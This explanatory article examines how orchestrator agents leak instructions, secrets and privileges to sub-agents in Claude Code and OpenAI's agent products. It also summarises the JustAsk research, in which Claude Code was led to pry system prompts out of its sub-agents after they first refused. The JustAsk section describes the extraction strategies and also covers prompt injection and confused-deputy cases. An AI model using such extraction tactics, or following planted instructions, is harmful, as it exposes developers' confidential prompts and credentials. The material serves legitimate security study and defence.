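# Confidentiality leaks between orchestrator agents and their sub-agents

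## Orchestrators, sub-agents and what can leak between them

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to read files, search the web or run programs. Developers use agents for programming and research. In many of these systems, an orchestrator agent takes the task from the user, divides it and gives parts of it to other agents, called sub-agents. Some sub-agents are created for a single task and shut down when it is done, while others are permanent services that may belong to a different company.

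Each handover passes text from one agent to another, and often access rights too. Some of this may be confidential, such as a customer's records, a password or the developer's instructions to the agent. A leak occurs when confidential information or access reaches an agent or person that should not have it. An attacker may cause a leak, but many happen without an attacker, for example when the orchestrator's model includes more in a request than the task requires.

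### How an agent works

The model takes in text and produces text, and it retains nothing between calls. In each call, it works only from its context, which is all the text it receives for that call. The harness, ordinary software around the model, builds the context, runs the tools and starts any sub-agents.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles the context and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as listing the files in a directory. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message without a tool request.

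Each new input therefore begins with the whole of the previous one, so a password that appears once in a command's output is sent to the model again on every later call. This continues until the context grows too long and the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, which may still contain the password.

The user writes only a small part of this. Before the user's first message, Codex inserts a description of what the agent may do on the machine, any instructions from a configuration file, and the name of the working directory. The system prompt comes before these and contains the developer's standing instructions, which users normally do not see.

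An agent's tools determine what it can access. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the company's coding agent can access the project's files and the recent history of changes to them, and can run any command that the user could type at the terminal. Such an agent can find a credential (a key, token or password that opens a service) in a forgotten settings file, even if nobody gave it one.

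### How an orchestrator delegates

An orchestrator starts a sub-agent with an ordinary tool call. The model writes a delegation message that sets the sub-agent's task. The harness opens a fresh context with a system prompt, a list of tools and the delegation message, then starts the cycle again for the sub-agent. When the sub-agent finishes, the harness copies its last message, the return message, into the orchestrator's context as the result of the tool call.

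Claude Code works this way. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the parent agent passes down only the text of its delegation message, and the sub-agent returns only its final message. The files that the sub-agent reads stay in its own context. The exception is a fork, a sub-agent that starts with a copy of the entire conversation so far. The harness also adds its own material to a new context, and the amount varies by product.

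Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends sub-agents mainly because they keep clutter out of the main conversation and can work in parallel. For example, a sub-agent can read dozens of files and return a short summary. The orchestrator and the sub-agent therefore see different things, which is useful for confidentiality, though developers did not introduce sub-agents for that purpose.

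Sub-agents are also less separate from the main agent than the word "agent" suggests. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent in which the main agent and all sub-agents run on the same program code. They differ in their system prompts, their permitted tools and, if the user chooses, the underlying model. Early versions gave every sub-agent the same tools as the main agent. The agents then confused their roles, and they interfered with each other when two of them updated the same to-do list. Bui responded by limiting each sub-agent to the tools its role requires. This also limits the damage from a mistake, since an agent without editing tools cannot spoil a file. This is one developer's experience with one system, and other products give sub-agents more tools by default. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation,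 sub-agents inherit the main conversation's tools with some exclusions.

### An example: the release task

Suppose a company maintains a software package that other programmers download from a public registry. One of its engineers has found a security flaw in how the package unpacks compressed archives, and nobody outside the company knows about it. The engineer asks a coding agent to finish the fix and publish a corrected version on Thursday.

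The agent holds the registry key, a credential that lets its holder publish new versions under the company's name. It also has a full description of the flaw, which would show an attacker how to break into the systems of users who haven't yet installed the corrected version. The agent acts as orchestrator and starts three sub-agents: a web researcher to look up the registry's current publishing rules, a code editor to complete and test the fix, and a writer to draft the release notes.

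| Sub-agent | What it needs | What it must not have |
|---|---|---|
| Web researcher | The question about publishing rules; tools to search the web and read pages | The registry key; the description of the flaw; the private source code; the release plan |
| Code editor | The description of the flaw; the affected files and their tests; the right to edit those files and run the tests | The registry key; access to the open web; the right to publish |
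| Writer of release notes | The list of changes that the company has cleared for publication; the version number and date; the right to write one draft file | The registry key; the technical details of the flaw; the changed code; the right to publish |

None of the three needs the key. Publishing is the last step, and the orchestrator or the harness can carry it out alone.

The description of the flaw is harder to handle. The code editor needs it to work, so the only protection left is to give that agent no way of sending it out. The release notes have to tell users that the update matters for their security without revealing how to exploit the old version. Someone has to decide how much the notes can say before the writer gets its delegation message. Otherwise the orchestrator's model will decide, perhaps differently each time.

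### What can leak, and in which direction

Three kinds of thing are at stake in the release task: instructions, secrets and privileges. Instructions are system prompts and plans. They can be sensitive because a plan can contain the release date, and an attacker can learn from a system prompt which rules an agent follows and which tools it has. Secrets are data: personal records, keys, unreleased code and the description of the flaw.

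A privilege is either the right to use a service or change a file, or the authority to have one's text treated as an instruction. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, use the term "authority drift" for a common problem in chains of agents. By the time a tool acts, the permission behind the action has become broader, longer-lived or harder to trace than the one the user gave. For example, a sub-agent whose job is to summarise documents ends up with the right to alter them.

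The registry key is a secret that also grants the right to publish. Surapani and colleagues point out that a fixed key works for whoever holds it, because the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from an impostor. An orchestrator that pastes the key into a delegation message therefore gives the right to publish to anyone who can read the message. But a sub-agent can also publish without seeing the key if the harness offers it a "publish" tool and supplies the key itself, so hiding credentials from a model does not by itself prevent the model from using them.

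Information can leak in four directions. It leaks down when the orchestrator mentions the flaw while explaining its request to the web researcher. It leaks up when the code editor returns the contents of a settings file along with its test results, or when the orchestrator questions a sub-agent until it reveals its hidden system prompt.

Sideways leaks pass between sub-agents through a shared file or a direct message. Whether sub-agents can message each other directly depends on the product and even the version. According to Anthropic's guide to using sub-agents, they cannot do so in Claude Code, but the company's developer documentation describes a messaging tool and a list of the other named agents that a sub-agent can write to. Anthropic's glossary also describes "agent teams", an experimental feature in which separate sessions share a task list and message each other.

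In the fourth direction, information leaks out of the system to a stranger. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a privacy benchmark for multi-agent systems, distinguishes seven channels. Shared memory and messages between agents are internal, while final answers, data sent to tools, data returned by tools, logs and stored files all cross the system's boundary. Safety checks concentrate on the final answer. In the release task, the web researcher could type the description of the flaw into a search engine and still return a summary of the publishing rules with nothing confidential in it.

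### Planted text and ranked instructions

Prompt injection means planting text in material an agent will read, such as a web page, file or email, so that the agent follows it as an instruction. It can succeed because the model receives instructions and data as text in the same context. For example, a page about publishing rules might contain an instruction for any agent reading it to send its notes to a certain address.

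An instruction hierarchy ranks sources of instructions to determine which instruction takes priority when two conflict. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces several model makers' schemes to one scale, with system-level instructions at the top, then the user's messages, then tool output. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the ranking the Chain of Command and applies it to instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

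Developers train models to respect such rankings. Surapani and colleagues accept that this training makes unauthorised actions rarer, but they regard it as a first filter because a trained model is very likely to comply but never certain to.

Delegation causes a further difficulty because the model has to rely on the label that the harness gives each piece of text. He and colleagues show that harnesses present a delegation message to the sub-agent as a user message, although the orchestrator's model wrote it. If the orchestrator copies a sentence from a web page into that message, the sentence gains the rank of a user message and loses its provenance, the record of where it came from.

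Surapani and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains a request to make a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user had allowed only reading. The sub-agent's credential is valid, so the payment goes through, and the bank cannot tell that the order came from an email. Computer scientists have long called this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate powers uses them on behalf of someone who has none.

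### Confidentiality and data minimisation

If the code editor's work ends up on a public website, an unauthorised party has the data, which is a breach of confidentiality. If the orchestrator sends the description of the flaw to the web researcher and the description goes no further, no outsider has learned anything, but this still breaches data minimisation, the rule that each agent receives only the data its own task needs.

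El Yagoubi and colleagues found a clear case of such a leak in a healthcare system. A scheduling agent included the patient's complete medical record in its delegation message to a second agent, which only had to verify something. Any check of the final output would have missed the leak, because the appointment confirmation contained nothing confidential.

They make the rule testable by letting *V* be the set of private items in a scenario and *A* the subset that the task requires. A leak occurs if any item in *V* but outside *A* appears in a channel, and *A* can differ between channels. For the release task, *V* would contain the registry key, the description of the flaw, the private source code and the release date. *A* is empty for messages to the web researcher, but for messages to the code editor it contains the description of the flaw and the affected part of the source code.

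Treating internal sharing as a leak can be criticized as too strict, because the agents belong to one system, often run on the same model, and all work for the same user. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish between exposure inside a system, transmission across a trust boundary, and actual harm, and they treat their measure as a proxy for possible harm. However, the law already applies to internal sharing in some fields. They cite Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the "minimum necessary" standard in American health law.

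The stronger, practical reply is that every extra context holding a secret adds ways for the secret to get out. The web researcher reads pages written by strangers, any of which may contain planted instructions, and its search tool can send data out. If it had never received the description of the flaw, a successful injection could not have extracted that description from its context. Stored copies add to the risk. Claude Code saves each message and tool result to a plain-text file on the user's machine, and keeps the records of sub-agents in separate files that outlast the main conversation. Anyone who later obtains those files can read what the orchestrator shared unnecessarily.

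Strict minimisation also has a limit, because items that are harmless separately may be harmful together. Surapani and colleagues compare this to an old database problem, in which an attacker could work out a protected figure through a series of permitted queries. In the release task, the writer can legitimately know that a security update is due on Thursday, and the code editor has to know which file has changed. A stranger who got the date from one and the name of the archive-unpacking file from the other would have a good idea of where to look for the flaw and how long there was to exploit it.

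## What Claude Code and OpenAI's agents pass to sub-agents by design

In the release task, the orchestrator has no reason to send the registry key to any of its three sub-agents, but a sub-agent that can open files might find the key itself. Context isolation means that a sub-agent starts without the text in the orchestrator's context. Access isolation means that it also lacks the tools, files and credentials it would need to fetch that text or act on it. By default, Claude Code and OpenAI's agent products provide a good deal of context isolation but little access isolation.

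Anthropic and OpenAI describe these defaults in undated documentation that changes often, so each date below is the date of a saved copy.

### The context of a new Claude Code sub-agent

Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* (23 November 2026) lists what the harness puts into a new sub-agent's context. Unless the sub-agent is a fork, its only information about the conversation so far comes from the delegation message.

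The harness then adds material that nobody selected for the task. The sub-agent gets a few details such as the working directory, and its own system prompt, which an attacker can try to extract by questioning the sub-agent. It also gets the CLAUDE.md files, where users and organisations write standing instructions for the agent. These include the user's personal file, which applies to every project. If the project uses Git for version control, the harness adds a snapshot of the repository's state, including the branch name and recent commits.

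Such additions can reveal what the orchestrator carefully left out of its delegation message. Suppose the engineer has committed part of the fix under the title "Reject unsafe paths when unpacking archives". The orchestrator might ask the web researcher only about publishing rules, but the researcher would still see that title in the snapshot and learn where the flaw is. If a CLAUDE.md file mentioned Thursday's release, the researcher would see that too.

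Two of Claude Code's built-in sub-agents, Explore and Plan, start without the CLAUDE.md files or the Git snapshot, which Anthropic leaves out for speed and cost. For other sub-agents, a developer can leave out most CLAUDE.md files with a setting called `omitClaudeMd`, although an organisation's policy files normally still load. The setting is recent and does not appear in the list of options in a July 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. The developer can turn off the Git snapshot but cannot choose which sub-agents receive it.

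### Forks

A fork gets the parent's system prompt, tools and conversation. It still returns only a final result, so its intermediate work stays out of the parent's conversation. If the orchestrator forked itself to draft the release notes, the fork would start with the full description of the flaw, and with the registry key too if an earlier command had printed it.

Forks suit tasks that need a lot of background. They also cost less than a fresh sub-agent given the same background, because the model provider can reuse its processing of the text that the fork and its parent share. Claude Code lets the model start forks without a request from the user by default, since version 2.1.232 in interactive terminal sessions and since version 2.1.302 in other sessions. A developer who relies on sub-agents starting fresh therefore has to forbid forks by adding a one-line deny rule for `Agent(fork)`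 to the settings.

### Tools and permissions in Claude Code

The tools a Claude Code sub-agent inherits include those of any connected Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that gives agents access to an outside service's functions through a common standard. Claude Code withholds a few built-in tools, such as the one for asking the user a question, from all sub-agents except forks. It withholds more from sub-agents that run in the background, as most do. A background sub-agent can still read and write files, run shell commands, search the web, fetch pages and message other agents. It can therefore read a private file and send the contents to a website, unless a permission rule or a sandbox (a restricted space for running programs) prevents it.

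The developer can replace this inheritance with a list of permitted tools. According to Anthropic, a tool missing from the list does not exist in the sub-agent's session, and the sub-agent cannot ask for it. The list does isolate access, but it allows or excludes whole tools, and the shell is a very broad tool. Anthropic's example of a restricted agent, "safe-researcher", has no tools for editing or writing files but keeps the shell, which can print a settings file.

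Blocking particular commands takes more work. A deny rule applies to the main conversation as well as the sub-agents, so a rule against the registry's publishing command would also stop the orchestrator from publishing on Thursday. To restrict one sub-agent, the developer can attach a hook, a script that the harness runs before a tool call and that can refuse it. Anthropic describes a database agent whose hook rejects any command containing words such as INSERT or DELETE. A similar filter for secrets would be much less reliable, because a program can read a file even if the command doesn't contain the file's name.

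Permission modes determine when Claude Code asks the user for approval. A sub-agent inherits the main conversation's mode unless a developer sets a different one in the sub-agent's definition. Claude Code ignores that setting when the main conversation's mode skips permission prompts, accepts file edits automatically, or leaves decisions to an automated classifier, so the user's looser rules for the orchestrator also apply to every sub-agent.

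Approvals can also spread from a sub-agent to the main conversation. When a background sub-agent needs permission, the prompt appears in the main session. If the user grants it for the rest of the session, the grant also covers the main conversation. Claude Code never treats an agent's message as the user's approval, and such a message cannot change a sub-agent's permission settings.

### Memory, records and return messages

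Claude Code does not load the main agent's automatic memory into an ordinary sub-agent. A developer can give the sub-agent its own memory, a folder of notes that it keeps between conversations. Anthropic recommends storing this folder inside the project, where colleagues can share it through version control. A code-editing sub-agent with such a memory might write down how the flaw works, and the next commit could then add that note to the repository. A memory with "user" scope stays out of the repository, but the sub-agent can use it in all the user's other projects.

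Switching memory on also enables the tools for reading, writing and editing files, so a developer who deliberately left those tools out should check which files the sub-agent can then open.

Claude Code keeps the record of each sub-agent's work for 30 days by default. The main agent can resume most finished sub-agents, and a resumed sub-agent gets back its full history, including tool results. If the code editor's test run printed the registry key in the morning, the key is in its context again when the orchestrator resumes it in the afternoon.

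When a sub-agent returns its message, Claude Code scans it for text that imitates the harness's own messages or mentions permission settings before the main agent's model reads it. The scan can insert backslashes and add a warning line, but it never removes anything. A separate header marks the message as the sub-agent's words, without the user's authority. These measures address planted instructions, and a secret key in the message would pass through unchanged.

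### OpenAI's Agents API

The Agents API lets developers run agents on OpenAI's harness. An agent can have an environment, which OpenAI's *Agents API* defines as an optional sandbox or computer where it can access files and run commands. In a guide dated 27 October 2026, OpenAI explains that each sub-agent has its own context but does not get a new environment. The orchestrator, which OpenAI calls the coordinator, shares one filesystem with all its sub-agents.

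Sub-agents also inherit the configured MCP tools and their credentials, the list of allowed tools, and the web search settings. They can run the environment's command-line programs. The only tools they cannot use are function tools, which the developer's own application runs. The guide describes no setting that gives one sub-agent fewer MCP tools than another.

In one of OpenAI's examples, which is close to the release task, the coordinator prepares release notes from a repository. One sub-agent looks for changes that customers will notice, and another checks the migration guides. Both sub-agents can open every file in the environment, including any unrelated to release notes.

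Developers can have trouble finding out afterwards what the agents told each other. The API sends the developer's application a stream of events, such as the creation of a sub-agent or the sending of a message, but these events can omit the message's text. A developer might therefore see that the coordinator wrote to the web researcher, but not whether it mentioned the flaw. Saved records help because they include each sub-agent's history and show which agent ran each command.

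The Responses API, OpenAI's more general interface to its models, has a multi-agent feature in beta that goes further in both respects. OpenAI's documentation, in a copy from 22 November 2026, describes a parameter called `fork_turns`, which the orchestrator's model sets to control how much of the conversation is passed on. In the sample output, it is set to "all". All agents have the same tools, including function tools. Messages between agents appear in the output only encrypted, so someone who stole the application's logs could not read them, but the developer cannot check them for leaks either.

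### Codex

According to OpenAI's *Codex* (11 March 2026), the company's coding agent runs by default without network access and in a sandbox that typically confines it to the current project folder. Sub-agents inherit this sandbox policy, according to OpenAI's *Subagents* (17 June 2026). A developer can define custom agents with stricter defaults, such as a read-only mode, but Codex overrides those defaults with any settings the user has chosen during the session. If the user has chosen `--yolo`, which turns off the sandbox and the approval prompts, new sub-agents also run without them.

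A newer version from OpenAI (3 September 2026) also covers ChatGPT Work, where sub-agents run in OpenAI's hosted environment and use the parent chat's tools. Users get no Codex-style sandbox or approval settings there. In June, Codex started sub-agents only when the user explicitly asked. By September, instructions in a project's AGENTS.md file could also trigger them, which means text in a repository can now cause Codex to start an agent with the user's sandbox rights.

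### The three products compared

| | Claude Code (23 November 2026) | Agents API (27 October 2026) | Codex (3 September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Absent, except in a fork, which gets all of it | Separate context; the guide does not specify what the coordinator copies into it | Separate thread, which returns a summary |
| System prompt | The sub-agent's own, plus CLAUDE.md files in most cases | Not covered | A custom agent's own instructions |
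| Files | The parent's working directory, or a separate copy of the repository on request | One filesystem for all agents | Whatever the parent's sandbox policy allows |
| Credentials | Any that its tools can reach; it can share the parent's MCP connections | Inherited with the MCP tools | The parent's MCP settings, unless the agent's file has its own |
| Tools | Most of the parent's, unless the definition lists fewer | The parent's MCP tools, web search and the command line; no function tools | The parent's MCP and skills settings, unless the agent's file has its own |
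| Memory | The main agent's is absent; an optional folder of its own | Not covered | Not covered |
| Logs | A separate file for each sub-agent, kept for 30 days | Events that may lack message text; a saved history for each sub-agent | A thread that the user can open |

Claude Code's separate copy of the repository is a Git worktree, which keeps the sub-agent's edits apart from the user's files. The checks Anthropic describes cover the folder a command runs in and Git commands that reach outside the copy. They may not stop a sub-agent from reading a file elsewhere on the machine if it has the path.

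### Which sub-agent could read the registry key

If the key is in a settings file in the project folder, all three sub-agents could read it with Claude Code's default tools, even if the orchestrator never mentions it, unless the session's permission rules prevent this. The web researcher is the most worrying because a planted instruction could make it send the key out.

A short tool list is enough to keep the key from the web researcher, which needs only the tools for searching and fetching pages, and from the writer, which needs only the tool for writing its draft. The code editor, however, has to run tests, and a test is a program that can open any file the user's account can open. To keep the key from this sub-agent, the company has to move the key out of its reach or use a sandbox to block the file. Making the sub-agent read-only, as Claude Code does with Explore, doesn't help because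 it only prevents changes.

In the Agents API, the answer depends on where the developer puts the key.

| Location of the key | Who can read it | Who can publish with it |
|---|---|---|
| A file in the shared environment | All agents | All agents |
| A variable for an MCP server that runs inside the environment | All agents, through the programs they run | All agents |
| A vault, for an MCP server that OpenAI connects to | No agent | All agents, if the allowed tools include publishing |
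| A vault, with a placeholder in the sandbox | No agent | All agents, by running a command |
| The developer's application, behind a function tool | No agent | The coordinator only |

OpenAI's *MCP connections* (10 September 2026) warns that code running in the environment can read the credentials of a server started there. In OpenAI's hosted environments, such servers work only with unrestricted network access, so a sub-agent that read the key from a server's settings would have an open connection to send it over.

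A vault stores credentials outside the agent's instructions and configuration. In the placeholder arrangement, which OpenAI describes in a copy of 31 October 2026, the sandbox contains a dummy value under the key's name. When a program sends the dummy value in a web request to an approved address, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real key. An agent that prints the value sees only the dummy. This protects the key from theft, but every agent in the environment can still use it to publish. A sub-agent that followed a planted instruction could publish a harmful version of the package under the company's name.

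Code in the sandbox cannot use the placeholder for computations such as signing a request. For those cases, OpenAI advises developers to keep the credential in their own application and offer the operation as a function tool. Sub-agents in the Agents API cannot call function tools, so this arrangement also lets only the coordinator publish, as the release task requires. In the Responses API, any agent can call such a function, so the application would have to check which agent was calling before it published anything.

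### Reasons for the broad defaults

Broad inheritance reduces set-up and makes a sub-agent less likely to fail halfway because it needs a tool that nobody thought to give it.

There is some evidence that well-equipped sub-agents do better work. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer et al., 2026) describes a system in which the main agent writes a program that starts many sub-agents at once. Each sub-agent can read and write files, run commands, search the web and start sub-agents of its own. Using OpenAI's GPT-5, the system scored 81.36% on 199 questions from Oolong, a benchmark that requires combining details scattered through documents of up to four million tokens (words or pieces of words). In earlier work with the same model, a single coding agent scored 71.75%, and a method that divided the document among model calls without tools scored 64.38%.

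The three designs differ in more than their tools, so the tools may not account for the whole gap. The test also involved no confidential data. More importantly for confidentiality, each sub-agent in this system worked in an isolated workspace and had no access to the parent's context or the other sub-agents. Lumer and colleagues' result therefore supports giving sub-agents capable tools, but not the orchestrator's files and credentials. Bui's experience with OpenDev counts against giving every sub-agent a full set of tools, since the agents confused their roles until he limited their tools.

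### What a developer can switch off

In Claude Code, a developer can forbid delegation, block particular kinds of sub-agent, or stop sub-agents from starting their own. By default, sub-agents can nest up to three layers below the main conversation. A developer can also connect an MCP server to a single sub-agent without giving the main conversation the server's tools. For the release task, the company could connect the registry to a fourth sub-agent that only publishes. The orchestrator would then have no publishing tool, although it could still delegate publishing to that sub-agent.

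Codex has delegation on by default, and a single setting turns it off. In the Agents API, delegation is off until the developer enables it for a session, and the choice holds for that session. A developer who wants agents with different rights can start a separate session for each. The web researcher's session could have web search and no environment, which would leave it no files to read. The developer's application would have to carry messages between the sessions, and it could inspect each one before passing it on. This takes more work than built-in delegation, as does any scheme that gives each agent narrower credentials.

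## Getting Claude Code's sub-agents to reveal their hidden prompts

None of these settings prevents an orchestrator from asking a sub-agent for its instructions. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Just Ask* how they got Claude Code to question its sub-agents until the sub-agents disclosed their system prompts. They then built JustAsk, an automated method that does the same to other models.

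### The Claude Code case

Claude Code ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at the time. The researchers told it that they wanted to compare its system prompt with those of its sub-agents, and asked to see its own first. It disclosed its prompt immediately, then passed the request on to the sub-agents, which refused. When the researchers told Claude Code to take a less direct approach, the sub-agents revealed their prompts too.

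The paper's introduction gives the length of Claude Code's own prompt as 6,973 tokens. According to the appendix, that is the total for five agents, and the main agent's prompt is only 1,707 tokens. Most of the text therefore came from the sub-agents that had refused at first.

The prompt for Explore, the read-only sub-agent, forbade creating, changing or deleting files. The prompt for the sub-agent that runs shell commands gave detailed rules for using Git safely. The main agent's prompt set out which security work the agent could help with, such as authorised testing, and which it had to refuse.

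A model can invent a plausible prompt, so Zheng and colleagues compared the Explore text with a copy others had recovered by unpacking Anthropic's published software. They used an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. The two versions scored 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. The wording differed but the prohibitions were the same, so this disclosure was genuine. Zheng and colleagues call the episode an anecdote and do not report how often the sub-agents refuse or reveal their prompts.

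Revealing the prompts did little harm, since the person asking was already running all five agents. But the orchestrator wrote all the questions for the sub-agents. An orchestrator could question another company's agent in the same way, and that agent's prompt may contain confidential material.

### Why indirect questions work

JustAsk has 28 fixed strategies, half of which use a single message and half a conversation over several turns. Zheng and colleagues sort them by two weaknesses in safety training that Wei and colleagues identified in 2023.

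One weakness is that a model may not recognize a request for its system prompt when the framing is unfamiliar. Training teaches a model to refuse requests that resemble the examples it has seen, and a plain demand for the system prompt is an obvious example to include. A request to translate the instructions, reformat them as a data file or finish a half-written configuration looks different, but a full answer reveals the same content.

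The other weakness is that developers train models to be helpful, which conflicts with keeping secrets. A question that appeals to authority, urgency, fairness or a favour owed can make refusal look unhelpful. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) cites a finding by Meincke and colleagues that appeals to authority and commitment can make models more likely to comply with objectionable requests. One of JustAsk's strategies appeals to the target as a fellow AI system, which is true when an orchestrator is asking.

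The longer strategies spread the request over a conversation. The questioner may start with something harmless and ask for slightly more each time, or make a false statement about the prompt so that the target corrects it. It may also ask for the whole prompt and, when refused, ask for only part of it.

In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex resisted for eleven turns. The questioner first introduced itself as a researcher, then asked about particular restrictions, and finally requested a complete template as a fictional example. Zheng and colleagues think the template reflects the real prompt, but they had no original to compare it with, and the model may well have invented the template because it was asked for fiction.

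Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, looked for the cause inside the model. For each word it writes, a model calculates how much weight to give every earlier word in its context. It turns raw scores into weights with an exponential function, so a word that scores 2 points higher than another gets about seven times the weight. In successful attacks, weight shifted from the line forbidding disclosure to the attacker's question during the first part of the answer, so the prohibition had less and less influence even though it was still in the context.

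### How JustAsk chooses a question

JustAsk has to decide between a strategy that has worked before and one it has hardly tried. It uses a standard rule called the upper confidence bound, which gives each strategy *s* a score:

UCB(*s*) = mean success of *s* + *c* · √(ln *N* / *n*ₛ)

*N* is the number of attempts so far, *n*ₛ is the number that used strategy *s*, and *c* sets how much the rule favours rarely tried strategies. Zheng and colleagues set *c* to √2 and allow 20 attempts per model.

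Suppose the agent has made ten attempts. It used self-reflection questions eight times, with four successes, and translation twice, with none. Self-reflection scores 0.50 + 0.76 = 1.26, and translation scores 0 + 1.52 = 1.52, so the agent tries translation again. If translation fails a third time, its score drops to 1.26 while self-reflection rises to 1.27, and the agent goes back to self-reflection.

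The published algorithm would not produce this example. It resets all counts to zero for each new model and stops at the first success, so every strategy it has already tried on that model has a success rate of zero. With 28 strategies and only 20 attempts, it would try a new one each time. The success rates can help only if the agent carries them over from one model to the next. The rule also had few chances to matter, since the first attempt succeeded on about 85% of the models.

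A separate test on Claude Sonnet 4 gives a better idea of what the method adds, because the researchers knew the system prompt. The scores measure similarity to that prompt.

| Approach | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no strategies | 0.801 | 0.800 | 0.801 |
| Strategies chosen at random | 0.713 | 0.757 | 0.867 |
| Strategies chosen by the rule | 0.756 | 0.867 | 0.889 |

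A plain request scored higher than the full method with three attempts and came within 0.09 of it with ten. The agent with the strategies outscored the same agent without them on five of six other models, but did worse on Mistral Large. The average gain across all six was 10.6%. The method is a modest improvement on asking plainly, and much of the leakage needs no special technique.

### Results on 41 models and five products

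Zheng and colleagues report that JustAsk succeeded on all 41 models they tested through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. A single request was enough for 33 models, and the other 8 needed several turns. Models available only through their makers' services took 4.8 turns on average, compared with 2.4 for models with downloadable weights and 1.3 for versions that others had modified. The paper is inconsistent about which models were difficult. For instance, OpenAI's o1 needed several turns according to one table but a single request according to another.

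They also tested five products, with up to 15 attempts each, and compared JustAsk with three earlier extraction methods.

| Product | JustAsk | Best earlier method | Weakest earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 0.872 | 0.919 | 0.573 |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 0.671 | 0.589 | 0.310 |
| Cursor Agent CLI | 0.621 | 0.618 | 0.347 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 0.680 | 0.450 | 0.423 |
| Copilot CLI | 0.669 | 0.455 | 0.416 |

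JustAsk's mean score is 0.703. The scores for Gemini CLI and Codex CLI are the most reliable because both tools are open source, so their real prompts are available for comparison. Zheng and colleagues describe no original prompts for the other three.

Long prompts may explain part of the gap between these products and the 0.94 for Explore. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier attack on prompts ranging from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000. The attack recovered less as the prompts grew longer and more structured, and it also did worse when software removed the model's reasoning and tool calls and passed on only the final answer. A Claude Code sub-agent also returns only its final message, but that message is free text and can contain an entire system prompt.

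### What "100% success" means

For the 41 models, Zheng and colleagues measured success by how closely the answers agreed with each other. They compared two answers to the same strategy, compared answers to different strategies, and averaged the two similarities. They counted an average of at least 0.7 as a successful extraction. All 41 models pass at that threshold, but only 37 would pass at 0.75, 30 at 0.80 and 19 at 0.85.

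Agreement is weaker evidence than accuracy, because a model can repeat the same mistake. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer. Step3, made by the Chinese company StepFun, named both OpenAI and DeepSeek, and still counted as a success with a score of 0.77.

Only 2% of the extractions were verbatim, all from one model, xAI's Grok. Another 29% contained specific rules and priorities. The remaining 68% contained little more than the model's identity and general statements about being helpful and safe, which many models would produce without any hidden prompt.

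Some of the targets may not have had a system prompt. A developer who calls a model through OpenRouter normally supplies it, as Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) did in a later experiment through the same service, reported in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*. A model with no system prompt can still consistently describe the behaviour it learned in training.

However, consistent answers can be accurate when there is a prompt to recover. Grok's extraction scored 0.89 against the prompt that xAI has published, and in tests with known prompts, agreement between answers correlated with accuracy at 0.94. This evidence does not settle the many cases in which the answer was generic.

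Zheng and colleagues also never report how similar two unrelated system prompts are. Without that baseline, a score of 0.7 is hard to interpret, and it does not mean that the attacker recovered 70% of the prompt. The weakest earlier methods scored between 0.31 and 0.57 on the five products, which suggests that poor guesses can score well above zero.

The blog post *Embeddings similarity threshold* reports an average similarity of about 0.43 between five mostly unrelated words, using the same family of embedding models as JustAsk. Jina AI's *On the size bias of text embeddings and its impact in search* explains that longer texts tend to score higher whatever their content. System prompts are long, and most of those in the study contain the same commitments to helpfulness, honesty and avoiding harm, so the baseline similarity between different models' prompts could be considerably higher than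 0.43. The JustAsk researchers could have measured this baseline by comparing each model's extraction with those of the other 40.

Two prompts can even score as very similar when they have opposite meanings. Li and colleagues changed an instruction to read a user's calendar and summarise coming events into an instruction to refuse to do so. A common measure of text similarity still rated the two at almost 97 out of 100. That measure compares texts word by word, unlike the one in JustAsk, but the example is a good reason to check whether an extraction preserves the actual rules.

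### "Do not reveal" instructions

The obvious defence is to tell the model to keep its prompt secret. Zheng and colleagues tested two versions on four models. The simple version was one sentence asking the model not to share its configuration. The detailed version, about 2,500 characters long, described the 28 strategies and told the model to refuse when it recognised one. Lower scores mean better protection.

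| Model | No defence | Simple instruction | Description of the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The simple instruction lowered the average by only 6.0%, and the detailed one by 18.4%. The test's design may be part of the reason. The researchers wrote the "real" prompts from what the models had earlier told them about themselves, so a model could score well by describing its usual behaviour, without revealing anything from the prompt it had just received. An instruction to keep quiet would do little to lower such a score, and it might protect a specific fact much better than these numbers suggest.

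The test does not measure leaks of specific facts. Earlier designs included planted keys, but Zheng and colleagues dropped them because such keys were impractical to extract and rarely appear in real prompts.

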